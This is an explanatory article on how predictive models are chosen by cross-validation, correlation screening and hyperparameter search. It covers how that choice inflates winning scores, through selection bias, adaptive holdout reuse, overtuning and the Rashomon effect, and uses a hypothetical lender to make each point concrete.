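# Interpreting models chosen by repeated validation and predictive correlation

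## How a model is chosen by correlation and repeated validation

In machine learning, model selection means choosing one predictive model from many candidates, usually the one that best predicted data it had not seen in training. Credit scores, diagnostic aids and demand forecasts commonly come from models chosen this way. People who interpret such a model normally start with the finished model and ask which inputs moved a prediction, or what relation between inputs and outcome the model has learned. To explain why it was chosen over hundreds of others that may have predicted almost as well, they also need to know how the search was done.

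### Models, features and data splits

A model here is a function that takes facts about a case, called features, and predicts an outcome, called the target. For example, a hypothetical lender might have records of 12,000 past loans, each with 200 features (income, existing debt, age of the bank account and so on). The target is whether the borrower defaulted within two years.

Training sets the model's parameters, such as the weight that a regression puts on income. A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before training starts, such as how heavily to penalise large weights. Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues (2023), in *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines*, note that users either set hyperparameters by hand or tune them by searching for values that predict held-out data well. Tuning therefore also uses the data to set values, but more slowly than training does.

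The lender uses training data to fit each model's parameters, validation data to choose between the candidate models, and test data to estimate how the chosen model will perform. It uses the test data only once, after the choice is final. It sets aside 2,000 loans for testing and uses the other 10,000 for training and validation.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) stress in *Model validation in machine learning* that a dataset's role depends on how it is used, not on its label. Data used to decide when to stop training a neural network are development data. If an analyst changes the model after a disappointing test result, the test set also becomes development data, and the lender needs a new test set.

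### Cross-validation, step by step

With a single validation set, a candidate can win because of which loans happened to land there. k-fold cross-validation reduces that dependence by giving every loan a turn. With k = 5, a candidate gets its validation score like this:

1. Shuffle the 10,000 loans and deal them into five folds of 2,000.
2. Hold out the first fold and train the candidate on the other 8,000 loans.
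3. Predict the 2,000 held-out loans and score the predictions.
4. Do the same for each of the other folds, training from scratch every time.
5. Average the five scores: CV = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅) / 5.

The lender's score could be the AUC, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Once all five models have been fitted and tested, every loan has exactly one prediction from a model that did not train on it. The analyst keeps the average score and can discard the five models.

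Baygin and colleagues suggest starting with five or ten folds, with two cautions. Any two of the five training sets share most of their loans, so the five scores are not independent and their spread is not an ordinary error bar. The folds must also match the intended use. If one borrower took out three loans, all three belong in the same fold, because otherwise the model can do well by recognising the borrower. They give the example of 600 short brain recordings from 30 people, which amount to 30 independent cases for any claim about new people. Repeating the cross-validation with fresh shuffles makes the score more stable but does not correct the error from splitting at the wrong level.

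### Correlation screening

Two hundred features may be more than the lender wants. Correlation screening reduces the number with little computation. The lender computes the correlation between each feature and default, ranks the features by the absolute value of that correlation, and keeps the top 10, 30 or 100.

The screen evaluates each feature separately, so it can keep three near-copies of the same income figure and drop a feature that matters only in combination with another. Because it uses only the size of the correlation, it can't distinguish a cause of default from a side effect of being about to default or a coincidence in these particular loans.

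When features outnumber cases, more features match the labels by chance, so it matters a great deal whether the analyst screens them before cross-validation or within each fold. Baygin and colleagues give a constructed example with 10,000 features of pure noise and 60 randomly labeled cases. If the analyst screens the features on all 60 cases and then cross-validates, the model gets 56 of 60 right, or 93.3%. If the analyst repeats the screen inside each fold, using only that fold's training cases, the model gets 31 right, or 51.7%. The first procedure suffers from leakage because the held-out labels have already helped to choose the features. Baygin and colleagues set these counts by hand for teaching, but modeled them on an effect that Ambroise and McLachlan had demonstrated in real gene-expression data.

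Sasse and colleagues cite a published paper that claimed 91% accuracy in predicting suicidality in young people from brain scans, and was retracted because its feature selection leaked in this way. They add that analysts are tempted to screen features once at the start because screening inside each fold takes more computation and gives a different list of features each time, which is awkward to interpret.

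### The full loop, with 720 candidates

A whole search goes round a loop. The analyst proposes candidates, scores them, looks at the scores, revises the proposals and scores again, then picks the winner and refits it on all the development data. One pass for the lender might cover these choices:

| Choice | Options | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing values | fill with the median; fill and add a column that flags the gap; copy from similar borrowers; estimate from the other features | 4 |
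| Feature screen | keep the top 10, 30 or 100 by correlation | 3 |
| Model type | logistic regression; random forest; gradient-boosted trees | 3 |
| Hyperparameter settings | 20 for each model type | 20 |

(Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. A random forest averages many decision trees, and gradient boosting adds trees one after another, each trained on the errors so far.)

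The options multiply to 4 × 3 × 3 × 20 = 720 candidate models in the first grid. Five-fold validation trains each candidate five times, which takes 3,600 training runs, and the final refit brings the total to 3,601. If the analyst notices that the best settings are all at the edge of the range and runs a second grid of the same size further out, the total is 1,440 candidates, but a report that covers only the second grid would still give 720.

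Standard software does the scoring and picking in one call. In scikit-learn's *GridSearchCV*, a tool from a widely used Python library, the default is five folds; the tool tries every combination on the grid, takes the one with the highest mean score and refits it on the whole dataset it was given. The documentation includes a small sample table with four candidates and two splits. The winner there scores 0.93 on one split and 0.78 on the other, while the runner-up scores 0.80 and 0.82. So the runner-up does better on one of the two splits and loses on the average. (The software labels these numbers "test" scores. They are validation scores in the sense used here, since they decide the choice.)

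Such a search selects a recipe for training a model. For the refit, the lender reruns the whole winning recipe on all 10,000 loans, filling in missing values, screening the features and training the trees. The screen may well keep a slightly different set of 30 features than it kept in any of the five folds. The resulting model is new and has no validation score of its own, so the lender's 2,000 test loans are the only direct check on it. If the lender then retrains on all its data, including the test loans, the model it deploys is untested.

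### What the deployed file contains

Suppose the selected model uses gradient-boosted trees with 30 features. The file sent to the server needs to contain only what is used to turn an application into a prediction.

| In the file | Not in the file |
| --- | --- |
| The winning treatment of missing values and its fill-in values | The other three treatments, and how candidates using them scored |
| The 30 features that the screen kept on all 10,000 loans | The shortlists from the five folds |
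| The fitted trees and their hyperparameter values | The 719 losing candidates and their scores |
| The cut-off for refusing a loan, if the lender stores it there | The reasons for searching these ranges, and for stopping |

Much of the information in the right-hand column exists for a while. After a grid search, a single object in memory holds both the table of all candidates' scores and the refitted winner. An analyst who saves only the winner, which is all that the server needs, loses the table. Saving the whole object keeps the table for that search, but neither file includes the earlier grids or what the analyst thought on seeing them.

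So that a similar model can be rebuilt later, scikit-learn's *Model persistence* recommends storing a reference to the training data, the source code, the software versions and the cross-validation score. This is narrower than a selection record, which covers which candidates the team tried, how they scored and why the team chose as it did. The recommended list omits the rejected candidates' scores, and some formats preserve even less. ONNX lets a server run the model without Python, but scikit-learn warns that the original Python object is lost and cannot be reconstructed.

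### Nested cross-validation

The winning validation score is the highest of 720, so it is probably inflated by some luck. This overstatement is called selection bias. Scoring the chosen model on an untouched test set avoids it. When there is too little data to set aside a test set, the usual remedy is nested cross-validation, which repeats the entire selection inside every fold.

The lender splits its 10,000 loans into five outer folds and holds out the first. It runs the complete 720-candidate search on the other 8,000 loans, which it splits into five inner folds. It then refits the winning candidate on all 8,000, predicts the 2,000 held-out loans, and records the score. It repeats this for each remaining outer fold. The held-out loans take no part in choosing the model that predicts them, so luck in the search cannot inflate the outer score.

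For K_o outer folds, K_i inner folds and |Λ| candidates, Baygin and colleagues count K_o(K_i·|Λ| + 1) training runs. Here that is 5 × (5 × 720 + 1) = 18,005. The lender still has no model to deploy, but can get one by running the search once more on all 10,000 loans, which takes another 3,601 runs. This final search gives no new estimate of performance, so the lender still uses the outer score as the estimate for the final model.

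The five outer folds can produce five different winners, such as a forest with 100 features in one fold and a regression with 10 in another. Sasse and colleagues report that this baffles students, because there seems to be no single model to write up. The outer score estimates how well the selection procedure performs, whichever candidate it returns. The winners are also useful to anyone interpreting the final model, since agreement among them suggests that the choice is stable under small changes in the data, while five different winners mean the reasons for preferring any of them were probably weak.

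Nested cross-validation isn't always necessary for choosing a model. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, compared it with ordinary "flat" cross-validation using 12 algorithms on 115 real datasets. Flat cross-validation generally picked an algorithm of practically the same quality as nested cross-validation did, provided the algorithms had few hyperparameters to tune. Their finding concerns the choice of algorithm, and they accept that the flat score is a biased estimate of how well the chosen algorithm will perform.

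### Who runs the loop

Analysts have long chosen models using their own scripts, and often still do. AutoML software automates the choice of data preparation, model type and hyperparameters, but gives the analyst less control. The analyst's prior knowledge still matters. In demonstrations on brain-imaging data, Sasse and colleagues found that two methods they had picked by hand beat the models that AutoML found. They had picked those methods because earlier work had shown that they did well on the same dataset, and they tentatively suggest that this explains the result. If so, part of the model selection had already happened in other researchers' work before the search began.

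The newest way to search for a model by validation score is to use AI agents that write and run training code. In AIDE, which *MLE-World* (2026) describes as the base of most later agents, the candidates are whole programs. A language model drafts a few, repairs those that crash, and otherwise makes one change at a time to the best program so far. The agent submits the program with the best validation score. Unlike the candidates in a grid search, these can't be listed in advance, because each depends on the scores before it.

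More recent agents need less of this scaffolding. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, let a single coding session run for 24 hours and manage its own search. With a strong language model, none of four more elaborate systems outperformed it. They also compared the submission chosen by validation score in each run with the one from the same run that had the best hidden test score. The chosen submission placed about 1.9 percentile points lower on the human leaderboard in the single session, and 6.8 points lower when the agent instead made many independent attempts.

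These systems are now good enough for real use. They are usually tested on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past Kaggle data-science competitions. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of these competitions in which the best system earns a medal rose from 17% in late 2024 to over 60% in early 2026. In *Beyond Solution-Centric Search* (2026), an agent called Iris reached 64.9% within 12 hours per task. These results call for some caution because several systems draw on web searches or libraries of past solutions that could include the winning entries for the same tasks. The leaderboard has paused new submissions, partly over such concerns.

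### Three questions about a chosen model

Suppose the lender's model refuses an applicant and she asks why. She could mean at least three things.

An applicant may want to know why the model gave this output for her. An analyst can answer from the file and her application, for instance with a feature attribution, which quantifies how much each input contributed to her score. Existing debt might have counted most.

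Or she may be asking what rule the model learned, such as how predicted risk changes with debt across all applicants and whether that effect depends on income. This is harder to answer, and with several hundred boosted trees, any short answer will be an approximation. But an analyst can examine the trees in the file for as long as necessary.

Another question is why the lender uses this model and not one of its rivals. If the boosted trees had a validation score of 0.781, and a logistic regression that would have accepted her had 0.779, the explanation would include the choice of AUC as the score, the ranges on the grid, how the loans were split into folds and possibly chance, none of which is recorded in the trees. An attribution can correctly measure how much her debt counted in this model without showing whether it would have counted as much in the regression.

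## Theory and simulation: the error in the winning score

The lender's boosted trees won with a validation score of 0.781. That score reflects both how well the trees predict default in general and how well they happened to suit the loans used to compare the candidates. Picking the highest score selects for both. Probability theory gives how much luck to expect in a winning score, and simulations are a good way to check this because whoever generates the data knows the true answer.

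### Why the highest score is too high

Each candidate's validation score is s = μ + e, where μ is its true accuracy on new cases and e is the error from scoring it on a limited number of them. If an analyst picks a candidate before seeing any scores, its error averages zero, but the error of the highest-scoring candidate tends to be positive. If two candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, the winner's error is negative only when both errors are negative, which happens about a quarter of the time. With 100 such candidates, the winner's error is almost never negative.

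Selection bias is the winner's average error. For k equally good candidates with independent, roughly normal errors,

selection bias = σ × m(k)

where σ is the standard error of a single score and m(k) is the average value of the largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution. That average is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. For large k it grows roughly like √(2 ln k), so each tenfold increase in candidates adds less than the one before.

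If 100 candidates are all truly 80% accurate and each is scored on 1,000 cases, the standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.26 percentage points. Multiplying by 2.51 gives a selection bias of 3.2 points, so the winner scores about 83.2%. On fresh cases it would score about 80%.

Independent errors are an unfavourable assumption. Candidates scored on the same cases tend to fail on the same hard ones, so their errors rise and fall together. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, each error splits into a part that all the candidates share and a part of the candidate's own, with standard deviation σ√(1 − ρ). The shared part moves every score equally and can't help anyone win. That leaves

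selection bias = σ × √(1 − ρ) × m(k)

At a correlation of 0.9, √(1 − ρ) is 0.32, and the bias in the example falls from 3.2 points to about 1.

| Candidates, all truly 80% accurate | Bias with independent errors | Bias with errors correlated at 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.9 points | 0.6 points |
| 100 | 3.2 points | 1.0 points |
| 1,000 | 4.1 points | 1.3 points |

High correlations are normal in practice. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) found that the scores of the 50 leading submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality were highly correlated across different splits of the data. They concluded that the best entries used related classifiers that failed on roughly the same cases. The lender's 720 candidates, which include 20 settings of the same random forest, would probably behave similarly. If the lender scored them by accuracy on 10,000 loans, with true accuracies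 near 80%, the formula would give a bias of about 1.3 points for independent errors and 0.4 points at a correlation of 0.9.

Real candidates also differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is genuine. Suppose the true accuracies of the 100 candidates vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 1.26 points, the same as the standard error, and the errors are again independent. On average, the winner scores about 84.5% but has a true accuracy of about 82.2%. Half of its lead over the average candidate is genuine, so the search was worth running, but the score is still more than two points too high.

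### How often the worse candidate wins

An inflated score does not harm the choice if the best candidate still wins, but the best candidate often loses. Suppose two candidates have true accuracies of 80.0% and 80.5%, each measured on 1,000 cases with independent errors. The difference between their scores averages 0.5 points and has a standard error of 1.78 points, so the worse candidate wins about 39% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take about 34,000 cases. Correlated errors also help here, because they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. At a correlation of 0.9, the worse candidate wins about 19% of the time with 1,000 cases.

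The best candidate is less likely to get the top score when there are more candidates. If one candidate is at 80.5% and 99 are at 80.0%, again with independent errors, the best one gets the top score in only about one search in 40.

This hardly matters for prediction, since the lender loses at most half a point of accuracy, but it does matter to an applicant who wants to know why the lender uses this model. The answer "It was the most accurate candidate" would be false in 39 out of 40 such searches, and no one could tell this from the winning score.

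### Searches that react to earlier scores

The formulas so far assume that someone listed the candidates before seeing any scores, as in the lender's first grid. But the analyst placed the second grid where the first grid's scores looked best, and an AI agent that keeps editing its best program so far reacts to scores at every step. Both are adaptive reuse of the validation data, which in the worst case causes far more error in the winning score than choosing from a fixed list.

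Blum and Hardt start from a standard bound for k candidates fixed in advance and scored on n cases. The probability that any of the k scores differs from its true value by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). With 100 candidates and 1,000 cases, all the scores are within 6.4 points of their true values with at least 95% probability. With a million candidates, the margin is 9.4 points. It grows slowly because it depends on k only through √(log(k)/n).

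Adaptive reuse breaks the bound because the bound counts only the candidates actually tried. Suppose the analyst learns one bit from each score, such as whether the new candidate beat the old best. After k scores she could have arrived at any of 2ᵏ different candidates, depending on the validation data, and a valid bound has to cover all of them. The logarithm of 2ᵏ is proportional to k, so the margin grows like √(k/n), with an extra logarithmic factor if each score gives more than one bit.

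The counting argument only gives a ceiling. Blum and Hardt showed that an analyst can actually produce errors of this order, with what they call a boosting attack. It needs no knowledge of the problem:

1. Submit k random lists of yes/no labels for the n cases.
2. Keep the lists that score 50% or better.
3. For each case, submit the label that most of the retained lists gave.

Each retained list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, by about 0.4/√n on average. The votes for a case therefore lean towards its correct label by an amount proportional to k/√n, while the random scatter in the vote grows only as √k. The ratio of lean to scatter is therefore proportional to √(k/n).

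With 1,000 cases and coin-flip labels, voting over 100 random lists gives a final score of about 57%, and voting over 1,000 lists gives about 71%. The best single list of 1,000 would score only about 55%. The true accuracy is 50% in every case.

Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 12,000 simulated labels, 4,000 of which were used to score submissions on a public leaderboard modeled on Kaggle's. The leaderboard gave a strongly biased estimate for the final submission, which was no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. Kaggle rounds scores to five decimal places, but this gave no protection because the rounding is far finer than the random error in a score.

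Honest analysts don't submit random labels, so √(k/n) describes an error that can occur but is a poor forecast of the error in an ordinary search. Blum and Hardt offer a reason why the error is often small. Analysts learn very little from the held-out data if they use it only to check whether a new model is clearly better than their previous best. The photo-quality competition had 1,785 scored submissions from 200 teams, and its public and private scores differed by no more than chance would explain. Re-tests of other competitions and benchmarks have mostly found the same.

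### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Both of the best-known protections limit what the analyst learns from each query. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a reusable holdout. The analyst has free access to the training data but can reach the held-out data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each quantity she asks about, such as a candidate's accuracy, it works as follows:

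1. Compute the value on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. Compare the gap between them with a threshold, for example 0.04, after adding random noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is smaller, return the training value.
4. If it is larger, return the held-out value with fresh noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

In step 3 the analyst gets back a number she could have computed herself, and learns only that the held-out data roughly agree. The noise makes the procedure differentially private, which means that changing any single held-out case barely changes the probability of any answer. She therefore learns too little about individual cases to tailor a model to them. Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of queries can be exponential in n, the number of held-out cases, as long as she overfits fewer than roughly n²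 times.

The proven guarantee is too weak to use directly. For 100 queries, a budget of ten overfits, a tolerance of ten percentage points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires nearly 14 million held-out cases. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that the proof's settings aren't meant for direct application, and they used looser ones in their experiments. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) later derived explicit confidence bounds for Thresholdout by bounding the mean squared error of its answers.

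Blum and Hardt's Ladder, designed for leaderboards, compares each new submission with the same team's best score so far. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it shows the old best again. With a margin of 0.01, the displayed score can improve at most about 100 times however many models the team submits, which keeps the number of possible histories small enough for the counting argument to give a useful bound. The maximum error is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). No method can do better than order √(log(k)/n), even for candidates fixed in advance.

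A second version sets the margin automatically, at about one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the best one so far. Under a boosting attack adapted to exploit it, this version's error was no larger than the error expected by chance in the best of k random submissions. On the real photo-quality submissions, it gave nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's leaderboard, with a few places swapped among the top ten.

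Blum and Hardt's guarantee assumes that each team uses one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of cases the Ladder needs for a given accuracy rises in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A team whose submission fails to beat its previous best also does not learn whether it fell short by a tenth of a point or by ten points, so the scores it sees are a poor record of how the rejected models compared. Anyone who later wants to explain the choice of model would need the full scores, which the organiser would have to keep privately.

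### Screening noise for correlations

Correlation screening is also a search, even if the analyst then fits only one model, because she has compared every feature with the target. David Freedman demonstrated this in *A Note on Screening Regression Equations* (1983). He generated 100 rows and 51 columns of independent random numbers and regressed one column on the other 50. He then kept only the variables that were significant at the 25% level and ran a second regression with them on the same 100 rows.

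Freedman did this ten times. Alexej (2017), in *Freedman’s paradox*, a blog post, repeated it 1,000 times, with these averages:

| | All 50 variables | Variables that passed the screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R² (share of the outcome's variance that the regression fits) | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| F statistic (near 1 when there is no relationship) | 1.05 | 3.28 |
| p-value of the whole regression | 0.50 | 0.011 |

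The first regression fits half the variance because 50 noise variables can always fit about half the variation in 100 numbers, and the F test allows for that. About 12 or 13 variables pass the screen. That many variables picked blindly would fit about 12.5% of the variance, but these fit 31% because Freedman picked them for fitting well. The second F test does not allow for this selection, since its formula assumes that the analyst chose the variables without looking at the outcome. The analyst ends up with a compact, highly significant regression in which every coefficient is meaningless.

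Cross-validation doesn't help if the screening comes first, as in the constructed example from Baygin and colleagues. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman make the same point in *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, where a classifier built on noise features appears to predict well because the screen used the whole sample. Chance correlations help explain the size of the effect. With the 60 cases that Baygin and colleagues used, the correlation between a noise feature and the labels has a standard deviation of about 0.13, so the strongest correlation among their 10,000 features will reach about 0.5 by chance.

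Dwork and colleagues showed that large samples don't remove the problem when there are as many features as cases. Their simulated analyst had 10,000 training cases, 10,000 held-out cases and 10,000 noise features. She kept a feature only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard error from zero in each. She then combined the 500 strongest of these features into a simple vote. Over 100 runs, the vote's accuracy on the held-out data averaged over 63%, while its true accuracy was 50%. Each check of a feature had revealed a little about the held-out labels, and the vote combined this information, as in the boosting attack.

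When the analyst made the same checks through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within the 0.04 threshold of the true accuracy. In a second simulation, 20 of the features had a real but weak relation to the label. The analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout, so the method hadn't blocked all discovery.

Selection also distorts the coefficients, which matter as much for interpretation as the predictive scores and overall significance examined in these simulations. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman’s paradox*, generated 40 rows of noise with 20 explanatory variables. They applied stepwise selection, which adds and removes variables one at a time according to their p-values, with their software's default cut-off of 0.15. Over 10,000 repetitions, the 95% confidence intervals for the selected coefficients contained the true value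 of zero only 41.9% of the time. With a cut-off of 0.05, the intervals would never contain zero, because a variable enters the model only when its interval excludes zero.

Lukacs and colleagues also tried a variable with a small true coefficient, 0.05. When stepwise selection kept it, the estimated coefficient averaged 0.168, more than three times the true value. In a sample of 40, an effect that small passes the cut-off only when chance exaggerates it. An analyst who takes an effect's size from a screened model will therefore tend to overstate it, even if she's right that the effect exists.

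Their remedy is to average each variable's coefficient over all possible models, counting it as zero in models that omit the variable, and weighting each model by how well it fits after a penalty for its size. With 20 variables, that means 1,048,576 regressions. The intervals then contained the true value close to 95% of the time. The estimate for the weak effect averaged 0.031, which is still too low but much closer to the true value. This method leaves no single winning model to interpret. Lukacs and colleagues consider reliance on a single best model the real source of the problem, and stepwise selection only one example of it.

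Analysts usually have some reason to collect the features they do, so pure noise is an extreme case. Flack and Chang (1987), in *Frequency of Selecting Noise Variables in Subset Regression Analysis*, simulated searches in which some of the candidate variables were real predictors. In most samples, a large percentage of the selected variables were still noise, particularly when there were many candidates relative to observations. The adjusted R² was also highly inflated, because it corrects for the number of variables in the final model but not for those the analyst tried and dropped.

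### Tuning past the best model

Hyperparameter tuning usually involves fewer choices than feature screening, and many analysts regard it as safer. Cawley and Talbot (2010) tested that view in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They drew 1,000 samples of 64 cases from a simple artificial problem with two features and two classes. On each sample, they trained kernel ridge regression, which can draw smooth curved boundaries between classes, and tuned its hyperparameters step by step to reduce the four-fold cross-validation error.

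The cross-validation error fell at every step, as it had to. The true error, averaged over the samples, fell for about 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, which an analyst watching only the validation score would not have seen. The early steps found settings that were better in general, while the later ones found settings that suited the peculiarities of those 64 cases. The rise in this experiment was small on average but substantial in some samples.

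Cawley and Talbot attribute this to the variance of the validation score. An unbiased score is right on average for any one setting. People often recommend validation methods for this property, but it helps little when the analyst has only one sample and picks the setting with the lowest error in it. Cawley and Talbot kept the training data fixed, drew 100 different validation sets of 64 cases, and recorded which setting won on each. The winners ranged from models far too simple for the problem to models that had badly overfitted. With validation sets of 256 cases, the winning settings clustered much closer to the true optimum. Choosing by a slightly biased score with low variance can therefore give better settings than choosing by an unbiased score with high variance. The variance of k-fold cross-validation is also hard to measure. They cite a proof that no unbiased estimate of it exists,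 and significance tests that treat the folds as independent are invalid.

They then compared two versions of the same classifier on 13 benchmark datasets, mostly with a few hundred training cases each. One version used a single scale for all the features, and the other gave each feature its own scale. The second could reproduce the first exactly by setting the scales equal, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. But it was significantly better on only one dataset and significantly worse on most of the others. On the heart-disease data, the version with separate scales had a lower validation error (37.0 against 42.6, as a sum of squared errors) but a higher error rate on test data (22.8% against 16.7%).

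The more flexible version is called "automatic relevance determination" because a scale near zero effectively removes a feature from the model. On the heart-disease data, the search that chose these scales improved the validation score but made the predictions worse. This is a reason for caution about reading the scales as a ranking of which features matter, as anyone interpreting the tuned model would be tempted to do.

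Cawley and Talbot also measured how much a common shortcut inflates reported performance. The analyst chooses the hyperparameters using all the data, then cross-validates the model with those settings fixed. Compared with nested cross-validation, the shortcut gave a lower error estimate on all 13 datasets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points, with only two hyperparameters to tune. The difference was statistically significant on 11 of the datasets. These differences are small, but on many of the datasets they were similar to the typical difference between competing algorithms.

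The inflation also differs between algorithms, so it can change which one scores best. Many researchers had evaluated algorithms on these datasets by tuning on the first five of the 100 train-test splits and using the median settings for all 100. Under this protocol, kernel ridge regression appeared significantly better than two other algorithms that had been tuned separately in each split. When all three were tuned separately, they performed similarly. Part of the advantage came from testing on cases already used for tuning. The rest came from taking the median, which smooths out the unlucky settings that a user could get by tuning once on one sample. Cawley and Talbot confirmed this on artificial data, where the advantage remained even though the tuning and test cases didn't overlap.

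### How often tuning backfires

Cawley and Talbot showed that tuning can go past the best model, mostly with small samples. How often it happens in ordinary use is a different question, and Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, addressed it by reanalysing seven large collections of published tuning runs. Their definition follows the sequence of leaders in a search. Each time a candidate gets the best validation score so far, it becomes the leader. Then

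overtuning = true error of the final leader − lowest true error of any leader so far

Relative overtuning divides overtuning by the largest improvement in true error that any leader achieved over the starting settings. Suppose the starting settings have an error of 20%, a later leader reaches 16%, and the search ends on a leader with 17%. Overtuning is 1 point and relative overtuning is 1/4, so the search lost a quarter of its largest improvement. If it ended at 21%, relative overtuning would be 5/4, and the lender would have done better not to tune.

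Overtuning differs from selection bias. In the example of 100 candidates that are all truly 80% accurate, the winning score is 3.2 points too high, but overtuning is zero because every earlier leader was equally accurate. Schneider and colleagues argue that the inflated score is harmless in itself when choosing hyperparameters, since the search uses scores only to rank candidates. The inflation matters more to an auditor who relies on the score as evidence of performance.

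They set aside the runs in which tuning improved the test result by less than 0.001, about 38.5% of the total, because dividing by such a small gain makes the measure unstable. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning, and 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1. About 10% had severe overtuning, above 1, which means the search ended with a worse model than it started from. One collection showed almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs had some and more than 15% had severe overtuning.

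These figures may be somewhat too high. The true errors are estimates from a test set, and the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low, for the same reason that the highest validation score is too high. That would make an earlier leader look better than it was.

Schneider and colleagues modeled 14,400 random-search runs from one of the collections to find out what predicts overtuning. The runs covered ten datasets, with up to 500 candidates per run. The ratios below are converted from their fitted coefficients. The first column of ratios gives the change in the odds of any overtuning, and the second the change in relative overtuning when there is some.

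| Change in the search | Odds of overtuning | Typical size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) instead of a penalised linear model | × 5.0 | × 14.8 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) instead of a penalised linear model | × 3.8 | × 8.8 |
| Small neural network instead of a penalised linear model | × 3.3 | × 3.4 |
| AUC instead of accuracy as the score | × 2.1 | × 0.8 |
| Five-fold cross-validation instead of one validation set | × 0.75 | × 0.73 |
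| Five-fold cross-validation repeated five times, instead of one validation set | × 0.62 | × 0.61 |
| 5,000 cases instead of 500 | × 0.53 | × 0.66 |

The type of model has the largest effect by far. Boosted trees have many interacting hyperparameters and can fit almost anything, so a search has more ways to fit noise in the score. But the ranking of model types isn't universal. In two of the other collections, gradient-boosted trees were less prone to overtuning than neural networks. Schneider and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory.

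Longer searches made overtuning more likely, but the odds levelled off well before 500 candidates. Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of the scores so far to choose the next candidate, made overtuning slightly more likely than random search did, but about a quarter smaller when it occurred. So although Bayesian optimisation is the more adaptive method, its overtuning was far below the worst case that the theory allows. Earlier studies differ on whether longer searches widen the gap between validation and test scores. Schneider and colleagues cite one on 17 datasets that found no significant correlation between search length and this gap, and one on 64 datasets that found a positive correlation for Bayesian optimisation.

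The stopping rule that Schneider and colleagues examined reduced overtuning only a little, although Cawley and Talbot's curve makes stopping the search early look like the obvious remedy. They suggest that the rule may stop some searches before they reach settings that really are better, and that it relies on an unreliable estimate of the variance of cross-validation. Reshuffling the cases into new training and validation sets for each candidate slightly increased overtuning overall, though it helped when the analyst used a single validation set and scored by AUC. Repeated cross-validation was more dependable. For the lender, repeating five-fold cross-validation five times would increase the training runs for the first grid from 3,600 to 18,000.

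## Theory: why equal scores allow different models

Repeated cross-validation makes scores less noisy, which helps the lender pick the better of two unequal candidate models. But some candidates are equally good, or so nearly equal that the lender will never have enough data to tell them apart. These models may still refuse different applicants and rely on different features.

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) used the name "Rashomon effect" for cases where many different models have about the same error. The name comes from a film in which four witnesses agree on the facts of a crime but tell very different stories about it. His main example is a search for the best regression that uses five out of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and usually many of them give an error within 1% of the lowest. He wrote out three such equations for illustration, and each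 suggests that a different set of variables matters. They use 14 variables between them, and the only variable that appears twice has a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another.

Breiman had found the same effect in decision trees and neural networks. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights, and the runs reached 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

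### Two features that measure the same thing

Suppose the lender wants to predict how well a borrower will repay, on a scale where zero is average. Repayment depends on the borrower's ability to pay, z, which nobody observes. The lender has two substitutes for z: the income the borrower states on the form (x₁) and the income estimated from the borrower's bank records (x₂).

x₁ = z + e₁

x₂ = z + e₂

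y = z + u

Here y is repayment and u is the luck in repayment. The variables z and u each have variance 1, and the measurement errors e₁ and e₂ each have variance 0.1. All four are independent and normally distributed around zero.

The best model on x₁ alone multiplies it by 1/1.1, or 0.91. Its mean squared error is the variance of y minus the part the model predicts, 2 − 1/1.1 = 1.091. By symmetry, the best model on x₂ alone has the same error. A model that uses both features can average out some of the measurement error. It gives each feature a weight of 0.48 and has a mean squared error of 2 − 1/1.05 = 1.048. The one-feature models are only about 4% worse because most of the error comes from u, which no model can predict.

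The correlation between x₁ and x₂ is 0.91. Two normal variables with that correlation have opposite signs with probability arccos(0.91)/π, which is about 14%. So for about one borrower in seven, one model predicts better repayment than average and the other predicts worse. If the lender refuses everyone with a prediction below zero, whether these people get a loan depends on which of the two equally accurate models it uses.

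The feature attributions have nothing in common. One model's predictions come entirely from stated income and the other's entirely from bank records. (Some attribution methods share credit among correlated features, including features that the model ignores. They would make the two models look more alike than they are.)

### The Rashomon set

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

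R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

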